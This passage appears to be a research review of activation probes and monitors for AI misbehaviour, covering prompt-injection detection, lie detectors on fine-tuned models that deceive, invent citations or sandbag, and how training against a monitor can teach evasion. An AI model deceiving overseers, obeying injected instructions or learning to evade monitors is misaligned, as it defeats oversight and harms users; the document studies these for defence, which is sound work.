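The clearest loss of ranking comes from models that read images as well as text. Asking how to serve a dish is harmless if the photograph shows fresh food but harmful if the food is spoiled. In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) used two benchmarks of such requests, VSCBench and MSSBench. They trained linear probes on one benchmark and applied them to the other, using the models Qwen3-VL-8B and SmolVLM2-2.2B.

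The team set each threshold to give 5% false positives on the original benchmark. Probes moved from MSSBench to VSCBench flagged between 55.0% and 79.5% of harmless requests. In the other direction, the rate was between 1.7% and 13.6%. Setting new thresholds on harmless requests from the new benchmark brought the rate to between 4.2% and 5.1% in every case. Those results are slightly optimistic, because the team measured them on the same requests it used to set the thresholds.

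The reused probes' recall remained between 6.4% and 14.4%, compared with 34.4% to 88.9% for probes trained on the second benchmark. The reused probes were not much better than a monitor that flagged 5% of all requests at random, which would catch 5% of the harmful ones. Their AUROCs were between 0.48 and 0.67. Even choosing thresholds using the correct labels raised recall to only 6.9% to 14.8%.

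Probes trained on the target look somewhat better in this comparison than they are, because more than half the MSSBench records shared a photograph with the training data. When Zhang and colleagues tested only on unseen photographs, these probes caught between 29.9% and 41.3% of harmful requests, still well above what the reused probes caught.

These probes used activations for the image, which the models compute before they process the request. The probes could therefore detect dangerous-looking scenes but not what the user wanted to do. They worked on the benchmark they were fitted to because its labels depend mostly on the image. The photographs that count as hazardous differ between benchmarks, so a direction fitted to one was unlikely to work on the other.

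Other parts of the models contained the information a better monitor would need. The team paired safe and hazardous scenes with requests to describe the scene or act on it, creating groups of four combinations in which only one was unsafe. A probe on the last token of the prompt gave the unsafe combination the highest score in 95.8% of groups for Qwen and 93.0% for SmolVLM2. A probe that used only the image or only the request could do so in at most 50% of groups.

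### Seeing a malicious instruction and obeying it

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in emails, calendars or web pages that an agent may read. In one test case, the user asks when the next yoga class is, and the calendar contains an instruction to delete a file. The developer may want to detect that an attack is present, or that the agent is about to obey it. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (Sinha, 2026) shows that a probe can do the first almost perfectly but the second poorly.

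Sinha ran Qwen2.5-7B on 280 office tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection attacks. Forty cases had no attack. In 99, the model was exposed to an attack but did not make the unsafe tool call, and in the other 141 it did. Sinha first trained a probe to separate the 141 unsafe cases from the other 139. The table shows how many cases the probe flagged before the model acted.

| Case | Flagged before the action |
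|---|---|
| The model saw the attack and obeyed | 141 of 141 |
| The model saw the attack and did not obey | 99 of 99 |
| There was no attack | 18 of 40 |

Only 55% of all the alarms came before an unsafe action, although the first row looks like a perfect early warning. Raising an alarm on every case would have been right 50% of the time. The probe was working as an attack detector. It separated attacked-but-safe cases from clean ones with an AUROC of 1.000, so its false alarms on clean cases came from a badly placed threshold. Among attacked cases, its AUROC for predicting obedience was only 0.672, which changing the threshold could not improve.

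Sinha then retrained probes on attacked cases only, so they could not score well just by detecting an attack. Before the model acted, a logistic regression probe predicted whether it would obey with an AUROC of 0.853. The activations had already contained this signal, but the first training labels had not isolated it.

A plain text classifier did equally well, scoring 0.855 on what the agent had read. It used TF-IDF, which counts the words in a text and gives more weight to words that are rare elsewhere. The next table compares the two methods on three models. The stricter test keeps all cases with the same user task together, so a classifier cannot score higher by recognising a task from training.

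| Model | Activation probe | Word counts | Activation probe, stricter test | Word counts, stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.853 | 0.855 | 0.795 | 0.780 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.896 | 0.945 | 0.856 | 0.806 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.912 | 0.921 | 0.905 | 0.905 |

The activation probe did slightly better on the stricter test for two models and was level on the third, which is weak evidence that activations add much here. Activations had a clearer advantage at detecting the attack itself, where word counts scored 0.790 on Qwen and another text classifier scored 0.908. The model's own prediction of whether it would comply was much worse than either method, at 0.615.

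Obvious training does not always produce an attack detector. On Mistral, the first kind of probe predicted obedience fairly well (0.835) but tended to score safe cases that contained an attack below clean ones. On OLMo, it tracked both obedience and the presence of an attack. The mix of harmless cases may be part of the reason. Nearly nine in ten harmless cases for Mistral and OLMo contained an attack, compared with about seven in ten for Qwen, so the presence of an attack was less useful for separating the classes for those two models.

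None of the retrained probes is ready to trigger automatic blocking. To catch 90% of the unsafe Qwen cases, the logistic regression probe would also have to flag 34.3% of the attacked cases in which the model behaved safely. Sinha did not measure how often it flags cases with no attack. On four other styles of attack, the logistic regression probe's AUROC fell to 0.572, while the word-count classifier still scored 0.794. A simpler activation probe scored 0.756, but the test included only 33 unsafe cases.

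### Why features track topics and situations

In all three studies, the feature tracked something that usually accompanies the risk rather than the act on which the risk depended. Schwarz's probes responded to dangerous topics, Zhang and colleagues' to dangerous scenes, and Sinha's first probe to the presence of an attack. Each of these cues separates the classes well as long as the harmless examples lack it. Training then doesn't favor the act over the cue, so the probe tends to learn whichever signal is easier.

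Reuse makes false alarms more likely because the people who chose the harmless examples had a different purpose. A set of ordinary instructions is a reasonable contrast for finding a harmfulness direction, but it lacks the requests from moderators, security analysts and novelists that a monitor has to let through. The lie detector described earlier fired on stories and correct code for much the same reason.

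Wang, Wei and colleagues showed that probes for harmful requests can rely on how a request is phrased rather than on whether it is harmful. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request with something harmless and keep the structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of the rewritten requests. When GPT-4o also rephrased these harmless requests, the probes classified at least 82.7% of them correctly. A simple classifier based on word counts did nearly as well as the probes on the original test data, which suggests that the test was too easy.

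Probes for prompt injection can rely on even cruder cues. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found that text lengths and position in the conversation alone gave an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the standard kind of test. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, studied an agent that reads screenshots. Their probe separated clean screenshots from ones with a malicious banner almost perfectly, but it did not clearly separate the malicious banner from a banner of the same size and colour filled with gibberish. With only 20 test cases of each kind, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

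### Harmless data that would reveal the problem

A random sample of ordinary traffic is necessary for setting the threshold, but it may contain too few difficult cases to show what a feature tracks. For that, the test data should keep the suspected topic or situation and remove the harmful act:

| What the feature may be tracking | Harmless cases that would reveal it | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
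| The topic | Legitimate requests on the same topic | 69% to 99% (Schwarz) |
| The form of the request | Harmful requests rewritten with a harmless object | 63% to 92% (Wang, Wei and colleagues) |
| The presence of an attack | Attacked cases in which the model behaves well | 99 of 99 (Sinha) |
| The format of an attack | Harmless text laid out like an injected instruction | 92% to 98% (Kale and Vishwanath) |

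The same approach works for other reused features. A sandbagging monitor, for example, needs to be tested on honest wrong answers from a model that lacks the ability to answer correctly. Developers should also run a word-count classifier and a classifier that sees only text lengths on the same data. If either one performs as well as the feature, the test does not show that the feature detects anything deeper than these surface properties.

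Difficult harmless cases can cause many false alarms even if they are rare. Suppose 1% of traffic is legitimate work on dangerous topics and a monitor flags 80% of it. That produces 8,000 false alarms per million conversations, 80 times the number that a false-positive rate of 0.01% allows. A second, slower check could remove some of them, but it would have to run on every flagged conversation. Evaluations therefore need to weight the results on difficult cases by how common those cases are in real traffic. The overall false-positive rate can understate the problem if the sample contains few difficult cases, while a test made up entirely of them exaggerates it.

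The same data can help repair a probe. Kale and Vishwanath added matched harmless cases to the training data for probes on six open models. In applications the probes had seen during training, false alarms fell from 92–98% to 3–16% on harmless look-alikes and from 41–80% to 4–27% on conversations without an injection. With a threshold set on normal traffic, the probes caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, compared with 91% without the added data. False alarms also stayed low in new applications, but recall there depended on the model and on how the team set the threshold.

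This repair needs labelled attacks as well as harmless cases, so it produces a new probe rather than a reused one. The repair also can't supply facts that are missing from the conversation. Two people may send the same request to analyse malware when only one has permission to handle it. Schwarz suggests basing such decisions on verified information about the user's role and authorisation.

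## What further training does to a reused monitor

Most updates to a model don't use its monitors' scores, so any damage to the monitors is a side effect. A developer can also include a monitor's score in training, for example by penalising replies that trigger the monitor. Training then pushes the score down directly, whether or not the model behaves better.

### Monitors left unchanged after an update

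Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, fitted linear probes on two open models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and ran them unchanged on updated versions of those models. The probes targeted harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations, and requests that are unsafe rather than merely alarming. The updates were either quantisation, which stores a model's weights with less precision to save memory, or LoRA fine-tuning on general instructions, safety data or privacy data. None of the training used the probes' scores. The table covers 2,520 comparisons across six layers.

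| Update | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA fine-tuning of a quantised model | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The probes for personal information degraded most, with AUROC falling by at least 0.05 in 57% of comparisons. The probes for truly unsafe requests had a drop that large in only 8%, even though some of the updates trained the model's refusals. Performance at strict thresholds fell more than the AUROC drops suggest. For harmful requests, median AUROC fell by only 0.024, but median recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 10 percentage points.

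New probes fitted to the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance in the 42 cases Duan checked. The information was usually still in the activations, but along a different direction. Suppose a probe reads only the first of two numbers, so a text with activation (3, 2) scores 3. If fine-tuning rotates every activation by 90 degrees, the same text has activation (−2, 3), and the old probe scores it −2. A new probe that reads the second number scores it 3 again.

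After the updates that Shire and Kim studied, the probe still ranked requests well, and the failures came mainly from its threshold. A developer therefore has to check both the ranking and the threshold after an update.

### Lies that come from fine-tuning

Refitting a probe may not be enough if the new misbehaviour differs from the examples used to fit it. Cooney and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, fitted detectors separately for each model they tested, and most of the detectors still did badly on lies that came from fine-tuning.

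They began with lies that a prompt had asked for. They gave 31 open models, with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, trivia questions that each model could answer correctly under a neutral prompt. They then added one of 64 prompts that encourage honesty or 64 that encourage lying, and compared four detectors:

- **Instruction-based probe:** the probe Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had fitted to instructions to be honest or deceptive.
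- **"Did you lie?" probe:** a new probe that reads the activation at the model's yes-or-no answer to that question.
- **Unrelated questions:** a classifier that uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 questions that have nothing to do with the possible lie.
- **Reasoning judge:** GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the model's written reasoning as well as its reply.

All four worked better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71.

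The team then trained 13 model organisms from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters each. One type assumes the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. Another invents citations when answering questions about AI safety, and a third underperforms on mathematics questions in English. To make each one, the team wrote a prompt describing the hidden behaviour and collected replies from a model following it. GPT-5.5 lightly edited the replies, and the team fine-tuned the model on them without the prompt. The resulting models reason openly about the behaviour but deny it in their replies.

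The table gives medians. Balanced accuracy depends on the threshold, which the team set so that each detector flagged 1% of ordinary replies.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-based probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
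| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The reasoning judge reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies. The instruction-based probe had an AUROC of 0.75, well above chance, but a balanced accuracy of only 0.52, which suggests that a badly placed threshold caused part of its failure. The unrelated questions had little signal left at any threshold.

Fine-tuning isn't the only explanation for these drops. The team also ran the test for the hidden belief about gender on models that were following the original prompt without fine-tuning. The instruction-based probe and the unrelated questions were still close to chance on balanced accuracy, so they had trouble with this kind of lie with or without fine-tuning. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85, which makes fine-tuning the likelier cause of its drop after fine-tuning. The team ran this comparison for only one family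 of model organisms.

### Why the models' beliefs matter

Whether a reply is a lie depends on what the model believes, and fine-tuning may change that. A model trained to call the sky green may still believe it is blue, may now believe it is green, or may have learned to give the reply automatically. The reply is a lie only in the first case, so a test that labels every such reply a lie will penalise a detector for correctly not flagging the other two.

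Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of open model organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. The sandbagging audit team had itself written that its models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging". Both the failures and the successes of earlier lie detectors on such models are therefore hard to interpret.

To check beliefs in its own models, the team discarded any reply whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. This wasn't conclusive, because the training data had included reasoning and the models might have learned to recite it, so the team also used unfamiliar tasks that involve the belief indirectly. One task was to translate into French a sentence in which the speaker was pleased with a trip to the bakery. The French grammar depends on the speaker's gender. The two generations of Qwen model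 acted on the trained belief about gender in 60% and 78% of such tasks. On 94% of unfamiliar problems, the mathematics sandbaggers reasoned about underperforming.

Checking beliefs this way favoured the reasoning judge, because the team kept only cases in which the reasoning revealed the belief and then gave that reasoning to the judge. The judge's score of 0.82 is therefore weak evidence of how well it would do on models that don't write down what they believe. The problem is hard to avoid, because proving that a model believes something other than what it says is already a form of lie detection. Any test built this way leaves out lies that no available method can confirm.

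Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that a detector can be one of several tools for auditing a model. A moderate signal is useful for this even if it comes from general misbehaviour rather than lying. The strong hope is that detectors can support confident claims about a model's beliefs, such as a 95% probability that it doesn't think it has a particular goal. The researchers focus on the strong hope because a dangerous model might need to be aware of its goal in many situations to pursue it without being caught. They conclude that current methods are far from achieving the strong hope but that the weak one remains plausible.

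Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and a detector flags 65% of lies and correctly passes 65% of honest denials. If the model denies having the goal and the detector doesn't flag the denial, the chance falls only to 5.6%. Asking the model again helps little if the detector tends to make the same mistake each time.

The results may not apply to every kind of lying that models learn in training. All 13 models came from two closely related base models and were trained on replies produced by prompting. A model that began lying during ordinary training might differ internally. Hollinsworth and colleagues later recovered some of the loss on several of these models by using better, multi-layer probes.

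### Toxicity neurons after preference training

Training can also make a feature less active without removing it. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied this in GPT-2 medium. They fitted a probe for toxic comments and looked for neurons that push the model's activations in the probe's direction. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs of texts to make the preferred text in each pair more likely relative to the rejected, toxic one.

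After training, the average toxicity of the model's replies to provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The weights through which the toxic neurons affect the output barely changed, but the neurons fired less because small changes throughout the network moved the activations away from the region that triggers these neurons.

Later work found that these neurons explain only a small part of the improvement. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) took the pre-training-step versions of four models and set only their toxic neurons to the values they had after the training. In Llama-3.1-8B, changing the 256 neurons most aligned with toxicity lowered the toxicity score from 0.496 to 0.488, whereas the full training had lowered it to 0.241. The neurons thus accounted for about 3% of the effect in that model, and for about 2.5% to 24% across the four models. The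 rest came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons, with slightly more than half moving away from toxicity and the others towards it.

Neither team was testing monitors, but their results suggest that anyone using a toxicity neuron as one can't rely on checking that its weights haven't changed, because its readings can fall anyway. Lower readings are consistent with less toxic replies, but they don't show that the model has lost the ability to write toxic text. Because so much of the change happens outside the neuron, its readings could also stay low while other neurons produce a toxic reply. A probe on the residual stream, which adds up contributions from many neurons, might miss fewer of these cases, although fine-tuning can shift its direction too.

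### Moving a monitor to another model

Replacing the model altogether is a harder test, since the new model may have activations of a different size and no shared training history. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, give a theoretical reason to expect some monitors to survive the move. They prove that if two models give identical output scores for every input, then, under standard conditions, a single reversible linear map converts the final activations of one into those of the other. If x′ = Ax is the new activation, a probe with weights w on the old model has an exact counterpart on the new one:

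w · x = (A⁻¹ᵀ w) · x′

Real models only partly agree, so any such map is approximate. Lee and Kondor's method works as follows:

1. Fit a set of 11 probes on Qwen2.5-7B, for concepts such as toxicity, jailbreaks and positive or negative sentiment.
2. Run the same unlabelled texts through Qwen2.5-7B and the new model.
3. Fit a linear map that predicts, from the new model's activations, where the text would fall along the directions that the 11 probes read.
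4. Apply the old probes to the predicted values.

The table shows AUROC on the original model, a smaller model from the same family, and a model from another developer. The last column is a control using an untrained model with random weights.

| Concept | Qwen2.5-7B (original) | Qwen2.5-3B | Mistral-7B | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.952 | 0.926 | 0.580 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.974 | 0.932 | 0.669 | 0.522 |
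| Harmful content | 0.791 | 0.772 | 0.773 | 0.632 |
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.966 | 0.972 | 0.511 |
| Content needing moderation | 0.890 | 0.836 | 0.820 | 0.512 |

Most of the probes transferred well, but the jailbreak probe lost most of its usefulness on Mistral. A developer who had checked only the toxicity and sentiment probes would not have expected this.

Lee and Kondor also used the moved probes to choose between replies. The new model generated eight replies to each of 461 prompts, and the one chosen depended on the probes' combined score. The share of harmful prompts that received real help fell from 39.5% to 19.8% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 73.8% to 58.4% for Mistral. The chosen replies were refusals for 6% of harmless prompts on Qwen and 5% on Mistral. Picking the best of eight replies needs no threshold, so these refusal rates are not the monitor's false-positive rate. A monitor that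 blocked replies one at a time would still need a threshold suited to the new model.

The map keeps only the directions that the 11 probes use, so a probe for a concept unlike any of theirs should transfer poorly. Lee and Kondor see this as an advantage because a developer can measure, without any labels, how well the set of probes covers a new concept. In a test with a smaller set that didn't cover privacy violations, a privacy probe scored about 0.68 on both new models. Mapping the whole activation instead gave 0.93 to 0.95. The restricted map gives a useful warning of poor coverage, but in this case it also degraded a probe that would have worked with the whole activation.

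Concepts like toxicity are properties of a text that any competent model might represent. Whether a model is lying or sandbagging depends on that particular model, so good transfer for a toxicity monitor is weak evidence that a sandbagging monitor would transfer too.

### Penalising the monitor's score

So far, training has affected the monitors only by accident. Suppose a developer instead subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the monitor fires:

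| What the model does | Reward for the task | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaves, and the monitor fires | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Behaves well | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Misbehaves, and the monitor stays silent | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

Penalising high monitor scores rewards low scores, which the model can also get by misbehaving undetected. With the penalty, good behaviour earns more reward than detected misbehaviour, but undetected misbehaviour still earns the most. Increasing the penalty doesn't help, because it never applies to undetected misbehaviour. Whether the model learns to behave well or to avoid detection depends on which change training reaches first, and that depends on how easy each one is to learn.

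According to *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), training with a lie detector can make a model honest or teach it to evade the detector. The developer may be unable to tell which has happened, because the detector flags nothing in either case.

Many AI safety researchers call training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". The online discussion *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* raises the general objection that optimising against such a tool eventually makes it worse. Developers could then lose one of the few ways they have to check a model's behaviour without relying on what it writes.

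### The case for probes as rewards

The best evidence on the other side comes from Goodfire, which develops ways to shape training with interpretability tools. In *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), the company's researchers used hallucination probes to train Gemma 3 12B to make fewer false claims and to correct those it makes. A probe takes little enough compute to run on every training example, whereas checking each claim with a large model and a web search is slow and expensive.

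They used about 20,000 questions from the hallucination research of Obeso and colleagues. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, labelled claims in Gemma's answers as supported or not, and the team fitted probes to the labels. The system then works in four steps:

1. One probe finds each checkable claim as the model writes, and another estimates the chance that the claim is false.
2. If that chance is high, the model decides in a separate context whether to keep, retract or correct the claim, and writes a suitable response.
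3. During training, another probe scores the response. Retractions and corrections each have their own probe, because a good correction also has to supply the right fact.
4. The reward is this score multiplied by ratings for clarity and relevance, so an unreadable or irrelevant response earns little even if the probe scores it highly.

The scoring probes read a frozen copy of the original model, not the model in training. A model scored on its own activations could lower its score through internal changes that leave its text the same. The frozen copy's activations depend only on the text it is given, so the model in training can change its score only by writing something different. It could still learn to write text that the probe overrates, but people or another model can check that text.

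The full system, in which reward probes chose the best of 32 responses to each flagged claim, reduced hallucinations by 58%. Of this, 10 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place, and 13 came from retractions and corrections. The other 35 came from leaving those responses in the text, which seems to have made the model more careful in what it wrote next.

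Much of this gain doesn't depend on training against a probe. The original model, with the same monitoring and its corrections left in the text, achieved a reduction comparable to the 31% achieved by a trained version whose corrections were kept out of the text. Running the probes for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818, while the team estimates that using Gemini with web search instead would have cost about $344,064.

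### Whether the probes stayed valid

The main worry is that the model learned to please the probes without becoming more accurate. Prasad and colleagues made several checks:

- **An outside grader.** Gemini, not the probes, measured the final hallucination rate. This is the most important check, because a model that had only learned to satisfy the probes would not have improved on it.
- **The number of claims.** The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer and the original made 63.6, so it had not simply stopped saying things that could be wrong. With corrections left in the text, the number fell to 59.1.
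- **General quality.** In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini preferred the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time. Scores on standard benchmarks were similar, with the largest drop being two points on a general knowledge test.
- **The reward probes themselves.** The team used these probes to pick the best of 32 responses, first reading the original model and then the trained one. The share of successful corrections and retractions was essentially the same, so the probes still ranked responses well on the model they had trained.

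These checks are good evidence that the training worked as intended, but they have limits. Gemini had also labelled the data for the probes, so it could share their mistakes, although the team audited many of its judgments by hand. The comparison of the reward probes used a single training run, and *Steering RL Training*, which tested ways of preventing reward hacking, found that repeated runs are critical for judging such methods. It also found that models sometimes learned to exploit flaws in the monitors. Prasad and colleagues say that longer training might change their result.

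Hallucination is also a favourable case because someone can look up the facts. If a developer trained a model against a probe for hidden goals, they could not look up whether the model had given up its goal. They would have to rely on other detectors, which Cooney and colleagues found to be weak at detecting hidden beliefs.

Goodfire's Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath, who support this research, agree in The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Don't Fight Backprop* that the techniques are immature and probably shouldn't be used on frontier models today. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* leaves open whether using such methods on frontier models would be good overall, but says that failing to find out would be a clear mistake. This is a reasonable defence of small experiments like Goodfire's, but it doesn't answer the objection to relying on a monitor after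 training a model against it.

### Keeping some monitors out of training

The simplest safeguard is to use a monitor only to test finished models. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* explains why this differs from training against it. Suppose that only 10% of a developer's training methods produce an aligned model, and that a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. The developer trains a model with a randomly chosen method, discards it if it fails, and tries another method. The chance that a model that passes is aligned is:

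0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%

If the developer instead trains each model to pass the test, and the test is easy to get around, almost every misaligned model will pass too. The chance that a model that passes is misaligned then stays near 10%.

The calculation depends on favourable assumptions. With these numbers only 18% of models pass, so the developer would need between five and six complete training runs on average. The detector also has to distinguish aligned models from misaligned ones well. If 1% of models are aligned and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass, the chance that a passing model is aligned is only about 2%.

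A reader of the post added that the methods may succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a 50% chance that 20% of them work and a 50% chance that none do. On average, 10% still work, but a developer who keeps trying until a model passes would end up with an aligned model only about 35% of the time.

Testing also creates some selection pressure if developers use the results to decide what to try next, because they gradually favour methods that do well on that test. This pressure is much weaker than that from training on the score directly, and the post argues that experience with ordinary machine learning supports the distinction. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* replies that ordinary training objectives already contain many imperfect measures of alignment, and that some are more useful in training while others are better kept out of it.

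Goodfire's experiment is a small example of training with one monitor and reserving another. The probes that found false claims played no part in the reward, and they still worked on the trained model. With corrections left in the text, 85% of their alarms were right and they caught 56% of false claims. This result is encouraging, but a reserved monitor helps most when its mistakes differ from those of the monitor used in training, and two probes fitted to similar labels may miss the same cases.

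The evidence for scoring with a frozen copy comes mainly from the same experiment, which shows that training this way can succeed but not how much the frozen copy contributed. To measure that contribution, researchers would need to compare the experiment with otherwise identical runs that score the activations of the model being trained.

### Refitting after each update

The evidence for rechecking monitors after every round of fine-tuning is stronger, because Duan tested many updates and found frequent failures. Duan also tested a simple repair that needs no labels. It runs the same texts through the old and new models, fits a linear map from the new activations to the old ones, and applies the old probe to the mapped activations. In the earlier example of rotated activations, the map would turn (−2, 3) back into (3, 2).

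Duan tested this repair on 216 combinations of model, probe, layer and update, of which 111 needed it. All 111 met the target of recovering at least half the lost AUROC or raising it above 0.70. That target is lenient, but typical results exceeded it. The probes for personal information had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUROC, and the repair brought them back to about 0.86, roughly their original score. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs of texts made the scores much worse, so the repair depended on matching what the two models computed for the same text.

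This method suits monitors that classify prompts, like Duan's, because fine-tuning a model doesn't change whether a request is harmful. It could be misleading for a monitor of the model's own behavior, because the map treats every difference between the old and new models as drift to correct. If fine-tuning has taught the model to lie about something, the map might convert the new model's activations back into those of the honest model and hide the change.

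A monitor of conduct therefore needs labelled examples from the updated model, including examples of bad conduct. Nghiem and colleagues' trait monitor needed such examples when they moved it to one larger model. Examples of hidden lies are scarce, and Cooney and colleagues' results with refitted probes show that examples of prompted lying may be a poor substitute.

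## How reused signals are deployed and what they add to reading the text

A probe that makes too many mistakes to block users can still pick out conversations that deserve a closer look. Developers mostly use activation monitors this way. A probe scores all traffic, and a slower language model, or eventually a person, checks the high-scoring cases.

### What a second stage saves and what it can't recover

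People can't read everything. Goodfire points out that a single Anthropic investigation of cybersecurity incidents involved 481 million transcripts. Language models can read more, but Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), estimate that screening Claude 3.5 Sonnet's traffic with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku adds about 25% to the cost of running it. They calculate the cost of a two-stage system as:

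total cost = cost of stage 1 + f × cost of stage 2

Here f is the share of harmless conversations that the first stage passes on. The formula leaves out harmful conversations because they are rare. In the team's illustrative figures, a probe uses 0.1% as much compute as the main model, and a large text classifier uses 25%. If the probe passes on 5% of harmless conversations to the classifier, the total is 0.1% + 0.05 × 25% = 1.35% of the main model's compute.

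The two-stage system's errors depend on whether the probe and the classifier make the same mistakes. Suppose a million conversations include 100 bad ones. The probe selects 90% of the bad conversations and 5% of the harmless ones. The classifier would flag 90% of the bad conversations and 1% of the harmless ones if it ran on all of them. The two-stage system raises an alarm only when both flag a conversation.

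| System | Bad conversations caught | False alarms | Cost, relative to the main model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 90 | 49,995 | 0.1% |
| Classifier alone | 90 | 9,999 | 25% |
| Both, with independent errors | 81 | 500 | 1.35% |
| Both, with the same errors | 90 | 9,999 | 1.35% |

If the probe and the classifier make independent errors, running the probe first removes 95% of the classifier's false alarms but loses nine of the bad conversations the classifier would have caught. If they make the same errors, the probe selects everything the classifier would have flagged, so running it first only saves money. Real systems probably fall somewhere in between.

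The ten bad conversations that the probe fails to select never reach the classifier. A false alarm from the probe only uses some extra computing, so developers can set its threshold low. But Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that an attacker who finds a reliable way past the probe, which is the weaker first stage, will never face the stronger classifier.

### Anthropic's probes for weapons requests

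The team uses "representation re-use" to mean building classifiers on activations that the main model already computes. They trained theirs on about 70,000 artificial prompts, half of which were requests for information about biological weapons. So the classifiers reuse the model's computation rather than a feature found for another purpose.

A probe that averaged over all tokens did worse than the smallest text classifier they tried, which cost 0.6% as much as the main model. A moving average worked much better:

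mₜ = 0.5 sₜ + 0.5 mₜ₋₁

Here sₜ is the score for token t, and the prompt's score is the highest value of m. One token scoring 0.9 among zeros gives 0.45, while three in a row give 0.79. The probe can therefore detect a short harmful passage with less risk of a false alarm from one odd token. It performed better than a text classifier using 2% as much compute as the main model, but worse than one using 9%. A classifier made by retraining only the main model's last layer did about as well as a text classifier using 25%.

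Running either method before the strongest classifier cut costs to less than a tenth without a significant loss of performance. Some combinations did slightly better than the strongest classifier alone, which the team attributes to the two stages making different mistakes. But the attacks in the test came from people trying to beat other defences, so the results don't show how well the probes would work against someone trying to evade them.

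In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) had people directly attack a later monitoring system that covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe uses activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to produce a score as the model replies. If that score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 evaluates the exchange, and the final score weights the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%.

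This probe was hard to train because each label applied to a whole exchange, but the probe must score every token, and a harmful exchange may open harmlessly. The team therefore averaged scores over 16 tokens and weighted the training towards passages that the probe scored highest for harm. The probe could then score a harmless opening as harmless without a large penalty.

In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system in the background on real traffic. The probe escalated about 5.5% of queries to the classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Blocking everything the probe escalated would have led to about 110 times as many refusals. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computing at roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic.

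The next table compares this system with three earlier ones. A serious attack is one that got harmful detail on more than five of eight target questions.

| System | Computing, relative to the first row | Refusals in real traffic | Serious attacks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
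| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then a text classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The probe's clearest benefit is that it saves computing. The system using it had a slightly higher refusal rate than the two text classifiers it replaced, and the difference between one attack and two is too small to show that it is more secure. Anthropic also advertises an 87% drop in refusals, but that is relative to its original system's 0.38% refusal rate in an earlier study. The drop is about a third when compared with the first row of the table.

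### Gemini probes and very long prompts

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built cyberattack probes that also reuse only the model's computation. Their tests on long prompts show that a probe can fail badly when ordinary use differs from its training data. These prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, nearly all of them code, with a harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last block of code.

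| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Attacks rewritten as stories missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention-pooled probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% |
| Attention-pooled probe, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 35.5% |
| Probe using the highest score in each of 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.1% | 38.5% |
| The team's selected probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
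| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

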